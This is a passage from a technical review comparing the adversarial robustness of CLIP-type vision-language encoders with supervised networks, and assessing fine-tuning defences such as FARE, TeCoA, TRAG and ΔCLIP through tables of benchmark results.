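The argument is also about boundary distance, the numerator in the earlier formula for the smallest successful budget. It would apply even if both encoders were equally sensitive to pixel changes, so evidence for it is not evidence that the lack of a penalty for local instability makes CLIP worse than a supervised network.

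### The comparison on CIFAR

To isolate the effect of the training method, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways, each for 1,000 passes through the data. They altered the images in the same way for all three, except that ordinary supervised training used weaker colour changes. The table gives averages over five runs, using AutoAttack. Its last row comes from an experiment described below.

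| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | – | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Labels, contrastive loss | 95.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| No labels, contrastive loss (SimCLR) | 92.7% | 13.7% | 4.3% | 68.9% | 8.7% |
| SimCLR with fewer false negatives | 93.5% | 19.3% | 8.7% | – | – |

The network trained without labels was the most fragile on both datasets. A contrastive loss doesn't seem to be the problem in itself, since the most robust network on CIFAR-10 used one. On CIFAR-100, however, the supervised contrastive network was slightly less robust than the one trained with cross-entropy, which the argument about spreading doesn't predict.

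The difference is also modest. On CIFAR-10, the supervised contrastive network kept about as much accuracy at 2/255 as SimCLR kept at 1/255, so training without labels reduced the perturbation budget the network could withstand by somewhat less than a factor of two. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.0% with both ordinary supervised training and contrastive training without labels. Contrastive training may therefore affect how small a successful perturbation can be, but networks trained without it also fail at larger budgets.

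Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues also tested networks that recognize actions in videos. On clean videos from the UCF101 dataset, a contrastive method called TCLR was more accurate than supervised training, at 75.5% against 59.4%. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, however, it kept only 4.0%, while the supervised network kept 12.6%.

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, found the same ordering on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a 20-step PGD attack. Contrastive training without labels was the least robust of the methods they compared. Adding a supervised loss to the contrastive loss made the network more robust, which again suggests that the weakness comes from the missing labels rather than the contrastive comparison.

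### Removing the false negatives

Gupta and colleagues then changed the supposed cause. During SimCLR training, they stopped counting two images in a batch as a mismatch if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above a threshold. Early in training, similarities are unreliable, so the threshold started at 0.99 and fell to 0.7.

Accuracy at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, which closes just over half of the gap to supervised contrastive training. A fixed threshold of 0.9 gave 17.4%, and two existing methods for removing false negatives reached only 14.7% and 15.1%. Clean accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, and both existing methods had higher clean accuracy than the new one, so the improvement isn't simply a result of learning the classes better.

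This is the best evidence that false negatives contribute to fragility, because most of the training stayed the same. The paper is less clear about what changed. Its formula moves the suspected false negatives into the group of matching images, which would pull them together, but according to the text, the method avoids this. It is therefore unclear whether the training ignored these pairs or pulled them together. Gupta and colleagues also didn't measure whether the new encoder moved its embeddings less under attack or only placed them farther from the boundaries.

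### Conflicting results on ImageNet

ImageNet comparisons usually rely on networks that other groups have already trained, so the networks differ in more than their loss. Gupta and colleagues compared three versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, including MoCo v3 and DINO, which both train without labels. MoCo v3 uses an image-only contrastive loss, while DINO trains one network to imitate another without contrasting different images. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023) attacked the same kinds of network, plus an image encoder from a CLIP model, and got nearly opposite results.

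| Training | Gupta and colleagues: PGD, 1/255 | Gupta and colleagues: AutoAttack, 0.25/255 | *Battle of the Backbones*: PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 27.5% | 47.0% | 27.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 2.4% | 27.9% | 55.4% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 51.5% | 53.6% |
| CLIP | – | – | 47.9% |

The supervised networks each scored about the same in both studies, but MoCo v3 went from 2.4% to 55.4%, probably because the studies trained it differently after the contrastive stage. The clean accuracies in the first study, such as 76.7% for MoCo v3, are typical of a simple classifier on a frozen encoder. Those in *Battle of the Backbones* match networks with every layer trained further on ImageNet labels. That study's CLIP result therefore doesn't apply to zero-shot classification, but it does show that contrastive pretraining need not leave a network more fragile than supervised training from scratch.

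Even within the first study, contrastive loss doesn't explain the whole pattern. DINO has no negative pairs, yet it kept only half as much accuracy as the supervised network under PGD at 1/255, though it did better than the supervised network under AutoAttack at the smaller budget. SwAV, another image-only method without a contrastive loss, sorts images into clusters. With a ResNet-50, it kept 10.8% under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, compared with 16.2% for supervised training and 4.4% for SimCLR. Gupta and colleagues explain that SwAV also forces its embeddings to spread evenly, by keeping the clusters equal in size. That would preserve the argument about spreading, but it means this kind of fragility isn't specific to contrastive training.

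Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, dispute the division into fragile contrastive and sturdier non-contrastive methods. They tested seven image-only methods and a supervised network, all with a ResNet-50. MoCo v3 was the most robust of the eight, with an average accuracy of 40.5% across many attacks on ImageNet, compared with 34.5% for the supervised network, 32.6% for SwAV and 32.1% for SimCLR. Some of these attacks use a single perturbation for the whole dataset, which is a weaker test than one made for each image, but MoCo v3 also did best on the per-image attacks alone.

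Çağatan and colleagues found that MoCo's robustness depends strongly on parts other than its contrastive loss. All three versions are contrastive, but the first lost 71% of its accuracy on average, the second 52% and the third 46%. The researchers credit most of the improvement from the first version to the second to a small network added between the encoder and the loss. MoCo v3 lost 61% when a vision transformer replaced the ResNet-50. This may explain why the two studies disagree, because the poor MoCo v3 result from Gupta and colleagues was for a transformer.

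How image-only methods compare with supervised training also depends on the dataset and on fine-tuning. When Çağatan and colleagues attacked networks with frozen encoders using only a single step, four of the seven image-only methods beat the supervised network on ImageNet, but none did on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning, all seven beat it on CIFAR-10 and two beat it on CIFAR-100. They also measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. This weakens the argument that widely spread classes make a network fragile, but their networks differed in many other ways, whereas the two that Gupta and colleagues compared were nearly alike.

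### From images alone to images with captions

CLIP also has false negatives, which are other images' captions that fit the picture, but its loss never pushes two images apart directly. Captions also provide some of the information that labels would, because two dog photos with similar captions are drawn toward similar text embeddings. CLIP's training is probably between SimCLR and supervised contrastive training in this respect, so the CIFAR figures can't show how much fragility false negatives cause in CLIP.

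False negatives can disrupt image-text training. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) trained models on chest X-rays and their reports, where the same findings recur across many patients. With batches of 128, the models' ability to recognize findings rose early in training and then fell. With batches of 1,024, it collapsed almost to chance. Training became stable when the loss took into account which other reports were compatible with each X-ray, instead of treating the paired report as the only right answer. The same thing happened with both CLIP's loss and SigLIP's. The experiments measured accuracy on clean images, so whether the correction also makes a model more robust is an open question.

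*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) continued CLIP's training on perturbed images with a contrastive loss. This didn't improve robustness when the images came from ImageNet and the loss treated captions of other images in the same class as mismatches, or false negatives. With pictures and captions from the web, the same approach beat earlier methods that used cross-entropy. On ViT-B/16, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 averaged 33.6% across 14 datasets. The false negatives could explain the difference, but so could the richer web captions. Either way, a contrastive loss doesn't prevent an encoder from becoming fairly robust when the training images are perturbed.

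### CLIP-type models against supervised networks

A direct test would be to train the same image encoder twice on the same pictures, once with captions and CLIP's loss and once with labels and cross-entropy, and then attack both versions. No published study seems to have done this. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. As part of a comparison of 326 networks, it pairs vision-language models, including CLIP and SigLIP, with supervised networks of the same architecture.

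Their main measure is the share of clean accuracy that survives an attack at 8/255, combining a single-step attack with 10 steps of PGD. They also ran AutoAttack. Each cell gives the average for the supervised networks, then the average for the alternative.

| Compared with supervised networks | Pairs | Single-step attack and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |
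| Image-only training, frozen encoder | 13 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.08 → 0.06 |
| Image-only training, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Supervised training with a longer, modern recipe | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |

The vision-language models were more fragile under both tests. The difference under AutoAttack is statistically significant (p below 0.05), but the evidence for a difference under the other test is weak (p below 0.2). Some supervised networks appear several times because more than one vision-language model shares their architecture, so these p-values understate the uncertainty.

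Even if the difference is real, the contrastive loss may not be its cause. The vision-language models were trained on far larger and more varied image collections. Among supervised transformers, Hesse and colleagues found that training on the larger ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet lowered the AutoAttack score from 0.09 to 0.05. *Battle of the Backbones* reports a similar decline for the supervised ViT-Base, from 27.1% to 23.0% at 1/255. More varied training data could therefore account for part of CLIP's disadvantage.

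CLIP also classifies ImageNet pictures with an encoder that never trained on ImageNet's classes. So do the image-only networks with a frozen encoder, which also did worse than supervised ones in the main test. The image-only networks did better after fine-tuning, though that advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. A fairer comparison would therefore use classes that neither CLIP nor the supervised network had trained on.

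The last row of the table shows that testing only with PGD can overstate robustness. A different recipe for supervised training almost quadrupled the score in the main test but barely changed it under AutoAttack. This apparent gain is larger than any difference between supervised and contrastive training in the table. *Battle of the Backbones* used only PGD, and its fine-tuning recipe included several modern techniques, so part of the advantage it found for pretrained networks could also disappear under AutoAttack.

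CLIP's reputation for robustness is compatible with this weakness because it comes from tests on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, not adversarial attacks. OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) found that zero-shot CLIP models lose much less accuracy on such pictures than ImageNet classifiers do, shrinking the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these pictures by up to 75%. Hesse and colleagues confirmed this for sketches, silhouettes and similar images. Relative to clean accuracy, the vision-language models scored 1.00 on these images and the supervised networks 0.56, even though the vision-language models did worse under attack.

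### Softmax and sigmoid losses

SigLIP offers a way to check whether the comparison between pairs matters, because it replaces CLIP's softmax loss with a sigmoid loss that judges each pair separately. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced this loss:

$$L_{\text{sig}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\Big(1+e^{-s_{ij}\,(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau+b)}\Big).$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is +1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, and $b$ is a constant that the model learns. Adding the same amount to every similarity changes this loss but not CLIP's. Like CLIP's loss, though, the sigmoid loss approaches zero once every pair is clearly on the right side of the decision threshold, and it depends only on the embeddings of training images and texts. With a suitable $b$, the steep encoder in the two-pair example would again have the same loss as the stable one.

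Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024), in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, worked out which arrangements of embeddings minimize the sigmoid loss at different temperatures. At one extreme, the pairs are as far from one another as possible, at equal angles, and at the other, each image embedding points in the opposite direction from its caption's embedding. These results describe where the embeddings of training examples should lie, but many encoders with very different slopes could put them there.

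No published study seems to have trained otherwise identical models with the two losses and attacked their pixels. The comparison by Hesse and colleagues offers a faint hint, because its modern supervised recipe also scores each class separately. That recipe improved results under AutoAttack by only two hundredths, and it also changed the data augmentation and the length of training. A proper test would train the same encoder on the same captioned images with each loss, then attack both versions at budgets below 1/255. Measuring embedding movement and boundary distance separately would show whether any difference comes from the encoder's slope or from where it places the images.

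## Training the encoder to keep its embedding still

If large embedding movement makes CLIP fragile, an encoder whose embeddings move less should resist attacks better. Researchers have built many such encoders by continuing CLIP's training on attacked images. One method, FARE, is an especially useful test of this idea because it leaves most other suspected causes unchanged.

### How FARE works

Schlarmann and colleagues start with two identical copies of CLIP's image encoder. One copy, $f_0$, never changes. The other, $f$, learns from each training image $x$ in two steps:

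1. PGD searches within the perturbation budget for the altered image $z$ whose embedding $f(z)$ is farthest from the original embedding $f_0(x)$.
2. A training step adjusts the weights of $f$ to bring $f(z)$ closer to $f_0(x)$.

The loss is therefore

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{|z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(z)-f_0(x)\rVert^2 .$$

These embeddings are the encoder's raw outputs, before CLIP scales them to length 1. PGD takes ten steps per image. Training goes through ImageNet twice and uses about 0.2% as much compute as CLIP's original training. FARE uses no labels, captions or class prompts.

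The frozen copy rules out the trivial solution of giving every image the same embedding. An encoder that did this would be perfectly stable, but most of its embeddings would be far from the original ones, so its loss would be high. The search also includes the unperturbed image, so the loss limits how far the clean embedding drifts from the original.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small distance between the two encoders' outputs preserves the image's similarity to any text $t$. With $g$ as the text encoder,

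$$\big|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\lVert f_0(x)\rVert},\frac{2}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\right)\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert .$$

The two cosines differ by at most the distance between the two image embeddings after both are scaled to length 1. The factor in front comes from this scaling. The proof works for any two vectors, so the bound also holds when $f$ receives an attacked image and $f_0$ the clean one.

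The bound is too loose to guarantee that a label stays the same. ViT-B/32's raw embeddings have a length of about 10.4, so a shift of 1 could change each similarity by up to 0.19 and a margin by up to 0.38. To protect a margin of 0.013, the shift would have to stay below about 0.034, and FARE's encoders shift by much more than that. The theorem gives a reason to use the loss, but measuring how well it works requires attacking the trained encoder.

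### Accuracy before and after

FARE's loss acts directly on local instability. FARE leaves the prompt embeddings, the cosine rule and the number of input values unchanged. Clean image embeddings stay roughly where they were, so the modality gap and the margins probably don't change much, though Schlarmann and colleagues didn't measure them.

They trained versions of ViT-L/14 with FARE and with TeCoA, the older method that trains against fixed class prompts. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 other datasets. The attacks are the first two AutoAttack methods. The first column gives the budget used in training.

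| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |

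The second row is the most informative because FARE at 2/255 raised robust accuracy from zero to 46.1% while lowering clean ImageNet accuracy by less than a point. CLIP's prompts, comparison rule and input size therefore don't prevent considerable robustness. Larger margins probably don't explain the gain, because they would normally raise clean accuracy, which fell slightly.

The same thing happened when Schlarmann and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 with FARE at a smaller budget of 1/255. Its clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 62.2% to 62.1%, while its accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 0.0% to 32.9%. Under attack at 4/255, its accuracy was only 0.2%, so this encoder's robustness doesn't extend far beyond the budget it was trained at.

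FARE also works on larger models. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applied it to OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, an independently trained CLIP-type model. Clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.8%, while accuracy under perturbations of up to 2/255 rose from 0.0% to 48.4%.

Their main experiment gave the same kind of training to the text encoder instead. The method, LEAF, changes single characters in a caption and trains the text encoder to keep the edited caption's embedding close to the original one. On ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on news headlines with one altered character from 44.7% to 60.1%. Accuracy on attacked images stayed at 0.0%, because a stable text encoder doesn't help when the attacker changes only the image.

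Replacing the image encoder also protects models built on it. Schlarmann and colleagues put the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 into LLaVA without retraining the language model. LLaVA's captioning score under attack at 4/255 rose from 3.1 to 40.9, although its score on clean images fell from 115.5 to 102.4.

### How far the embeddings still move

To test FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images at 4/255, pushing each embedding as far as possible from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. The average squared distance was 903.8 for the original encoder and 81.9 for FARE trained at 4/255.

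These distances combine two effects, because fine-tuning moves the clean embedding before any attack begins. Let $d$ be the shift from fine-tuning and $m$ the further movement under attack. The squared distance is then

$$\lVert d+m\rVert^2=\lVert d\rVert^2+2\,d\cdot m+\lVert m\rVert^2 .$$

If reversing a small perturbation roughly reverses the movement $m$, the attacker can always choose the sign that makes $d\cdot m$ positive or zero. Then $\lVert m\rVert^2$ can't exceed the attacked squared distance minus the clean one, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the movement.

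| Encoder | Squared distance, clean | Squared distance, attacked | Estimated limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 | 30.1 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 | 8.4 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 | 5.9 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 | 8.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 | 6.5 |

By this estimate, FARE trained at 4/255 cut embedding movement to about a fifth of the original. Without the assumption about reversed perturbations, the movement is at most the sum of the two distances (6.9 for the clean shift and 9.0 under attack), which is about 16, or half the original. FARE trained at 2/255 allows somewhat more movement and is less robust to attacks at 4/255, as one would expect if movement causes the failures.

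### Why TeCoA is harder to interpret

According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), TeCoA's inventors wanted to avoid a side effect of standard adversarial training, which breaks the match between images and texts that zero-shot classification depends on. They kept the texts in the loss. For an attacked image $z$ of class $y$, TeCoA minimizes

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(z),\,g(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(z),\,g(t_k))/\tau}},$$

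where the sum covers the 1,000 ImageNet prompts and $\tau$ is the temperature. An encoder can lower this loss by moving its embeddings less under attack. It can also place clean embeddings farther from the boundaries between ImageNet classes, so that the same movement no longer changes the label. The loss rewards both.

TeCoA clearly changed more than the stability of the embeddings. Its clean embeddings drifted much farther from the original ones than FARE's did, and at 2/255 it raised clean ImageNet accuracy by more than five points. It also ignores the length of the embeddings, so a given distance may correspond to a different change in angle than in the original CLIP. Under the stricter calculation, which adds the two distances, TeCoA's embeddings at 4/255 could have moved by as much as 35, more than the original CLIP's 30, so these measurements alone don't prove that TeCoA reduced movement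 at all.

A comparison with FARE suggests that the margins mattered. At 4/255, the two methods seem to let the embedding move by similar amounts, but TeCoA keeps 11 points more accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset whose labels it trained on. It has no such advantage on the other datasets. Larger margins between ImageNet classes would explain both results, but so would an embedding that moves less in the directions that separate those classes.

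FARE's small lead on the other datasets at 4/255 comes entirely from PCAM, a set of medical images with two classes. FARE scores about 50% there with or without an attack, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, both methods average 31%.

TeCoA can also achieve better results than it first did. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original version used only two PGD steps per training image and a different optimizer. When Schlarmann and colleagues used ten steps and their own settings for a ViT-B/32 at 1/255, its robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 35.8% to 53.2%. Li and colleagues attributed TeCoA's failure at 8/255 to closely spaced prompts, but they used its released code, so the training settings may explain part of the failure.

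### A smoothness term in LAAT

Li and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same idea when they added a smoothness loss to LAAT. For an image $x$ and its attacked version $x+\delta$, the extra term is

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=-f(x)\cdot f(x+\delta),$$

with both outputs scaled to length 1. It is lowest when the attack doesn't turn the embedding at all. Unlike FARE, it compares the encoder with itself, so it needs a classification loss alongside it to prevent every image from getting the same embedding.

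In the earlier comparison of LAAT's parts, this term raised robust accuracy from 37.7% to 40.1%. Only about half of that gain comes from better resistance to the attack. Clean accuracy also rose, which would have lifted robust accuracy to 38.8% even if the same share of correct answers had survived the attack. Doubling the term's weight raised robust accuracy by another 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

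A small gain is unsurprising because the network had already undergone adversarial training, which indirectly penalizes harmful movement. The test also didn't use CLIP's image encoder, so it provides little evidence of how much a smoothness term would help CLIP.

### A contrastive loss with worst-case images

FARE replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with a different one, so its success doesn't show whether the contrastive loss itself hinders robustness. Researchers can test this by keeping the loss and changing only the training images. In the earlier example with two training pairs, the steep encoder had almost no loss on clean photos. If an attacker first alters the dog photo by 1/255, the photo's embedding turns 47 degrees and lands closer to the bicycle caption. The loss on that photo rises to more than 5, so training on it would make the encoder less steep.

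The web-caption experiment in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* used this approach with one million image-caption pairs. For each batch, two PGD steps at 1/255 altered all the images together to maximize the contrastive loss. The image encoder then learned to match the altered images with their captions, while the text encoder stayed frozen. On ViT-B/32, average accuracy over 14 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 0.05% to 34.9%, compared with 32.2% for TeCoA.

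An encoder trained with the contrastive loss can be robust at this budget, as the earlier ViT-B/16 result also suggested. Adding a FARE-like penalty on embedding movement hardly changed robust accuracy (35.0%), but it raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5%. The worst-case contrastive loss had apparently already reduced most of the movement that the penalty could have prevented. At larger budgets, the encoder's robust accuracy fell to 19.0% at 2/255 and 4.2% at 4/255.

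Part of that penalty compares the new encoder with the original one on the same attacked image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) also uses such a term. The term helps preserve what CLIP has learned, but it doesn't cleanly test stability, because the attack may also have moved the original encoder's embedding.

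In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an image encoder on attacked images from the start. They trained the model, ΔCLIP, first on about 5 billion samples at 112 pixels wide, then on fewer at 224 and 336 pixels. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. The table compares it with OpenAI's CLIP at 336 pixels and with FARE trained at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 4/255.

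| Dataset | OpenAI's CLIP | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| Car models | 79.4% / 0% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
| EuroSAT | 61.4% / 0% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP is almost as accurate as the ordinary CLIP on clean images and keeps most of that accuracy under attack, even though its input has 338,688 values, more than twice as many as at 224 pixels. On the car dataset, an attack lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy by less than four points, which is also striking because many of the classes are similar car models and ought to have small margins between them.

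ΔCLIP differs from the fine-tuned encoders in so many ways that we can't tell what produced its advantage. It is larger and was trained on different data, which included some machine-written captions. Wang and colleagues also added a loss for generating captions, and they trained the text encoder on clean images before freezing it. They suspect that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to that dataset, which would explain FARE's poor result on cars. Because of the captioning loss, ΔCLIP isolates the effect of the contrastive loss less well than *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, though it shows how much robustness a CLIP-type model can reach.

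### Newer fine-tuning and the direction of movement

Fine-tuning methods have continued to improve. The newest comparison is in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, where Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) propose a method called TRAG. They trained ViT-B/32 encoders on ImageNet and tested each one on 16 datasets, including ImageNet, at the same perturbation budget used to train it. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

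| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3% / 38.4% | 49.2% / 26.3% | 37.5% / 14.0% |
| FARE | 61.9% / 38.7% | 57.1% / 29.3% | 47.7% / 17.9% |
| TRAG | 63.7% / 44.4% | 59.6% / 35.1% | 54.6% / 22.2% |

The original CLIP has 65.6% accuracy on clean images from these datasets and 0.35% under attack at 2/255. With the larger ViT-L/14, TRAG reaches 70.8% on clean images and 49.5% under attack at the same budget.

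Cui and colleagues also attacked an undefended SigLIP, which earlier tests had not subjected to a gradient-based pixel attack. On clean Flickr30k photographs, SigLIP ranked a correct caption first 88.3% of the time. Under attack at 2/255, this fell to 1.0%, while a CLIP model with the same architecture fell from 82.6% to 0.3%. SigLIP's pair-by-pair loss evidently doesn't make it robust to such attacks either.

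TRAG builds on the fact that only some movements can change a label. Write $\Delta r$ for the difference between the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image and the original clean embedding, both scaled to length 1. Penalizing $\lVert\Delta r\rVert^2$, as FARE does with raw embeddings, treats all directions alike. TRAG instead uses a weighted penalty,

$$\Delta r^{\top}M_x\,\Delta r,$$

where the matrix $M_x$ gives more weight to directions in which text embeddings shift when the input words vary slightly. The texts most relevant to the image count most. TRAG adds this penalty to TeCoA's classification loss.

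Their measurements show that distance from the original embedding predicts robustness poorly. AGFT, another recent method, trains the encoder to reproduce a softened version of the original CLIP's predictions. The next table covers 15 datasets at 2/255, and its last column gives the share of the original CLIP's correct predictions that survive the attack.

| Method | Squared distance, clean | Squared distance, attacked | Predictions that survive |
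|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.161 | 0.194 | 39.7% |
| TRAG | 0.242 | 0.271 | 46.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.444 | 0.476 | 34.5% |
| AGFT | 0.599 | 0.613 | 45.0% |

AGFT's clean embeddings lie about 45 degrees from the original ones, yet more of its predictions survive the attack than FARE's. Most of the distance comes from fine-tuning, and the attack adds only 0.014 for AGFT, the smallest increase of the four. Fine-tuning can therefore move an encoder's embeddings a long way and still leave them fairly steady under attack.

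The choice of penalized directions seems to affect clean accuracy more than robustness. Cui and colleagues tried several penalties with the same training procedure. Penalizing all directions equally gave 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy. Matching the original CLIP's predictions, which mainly penalizes movement between likely classes, gave 54.8% and 34.9%. TRAG gave 59.6% and 35.1%.

Such figures warrant caution because two studies disagree about TGA-ZSR, a method that guides the encoder's attention with text. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, it kept 37.9% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Cui and colleagues report 29.3% at the larger perturbation of 2/255, using two of AutoAttack's methods. The training runs may differ, or one of the evaluations may be faulty.

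### What a successful repair leaves open

Reducing local instability makes CLIP more robust, but that doesn't explain why CLIP became unstable. A penalty on embedding movement could work whether the instability came from the contrastive loss, the architecture or the training images. Adversarial training also makes classifiers trained on labels more robust, so its success on CLIP isn't evidence of a weakness specific to contrastive training.

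FARE shows that CLIP can become much more robust without wider-spaced prompts, but this doesn't rule out small margins as a contributing cause. By the earlier budget formula, doubling the distance to the boundary would double the smallest successful budget, just as halving the embedding's movement does.

FARE at 4/255 still loses more than half of its clean ImageNet accuracy under an attack of the same size, and its average clean accuracy on the other datasets is 12 points below the original CLIP's.

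Fine-tuning may also change which features the encoder uses. FARE at 4/255 classifies sketches of ImageNet objects almost as well as the original CLIP (56.7% against 59.6%), but its clean accuracy falls from 79.2% to 58.1% on flower species and from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT's satellite images. This pattern would appear if the encoder had learned to ignore fine texture and subtle colour, since sketches contain little of either. Familiarity could also explain part of the difference, because the sketches show the same classes as FARE's training photographs. If FARE does discard fine detail, some of its robustness comes from using less of the image rather than from responding more steadily to the same features.
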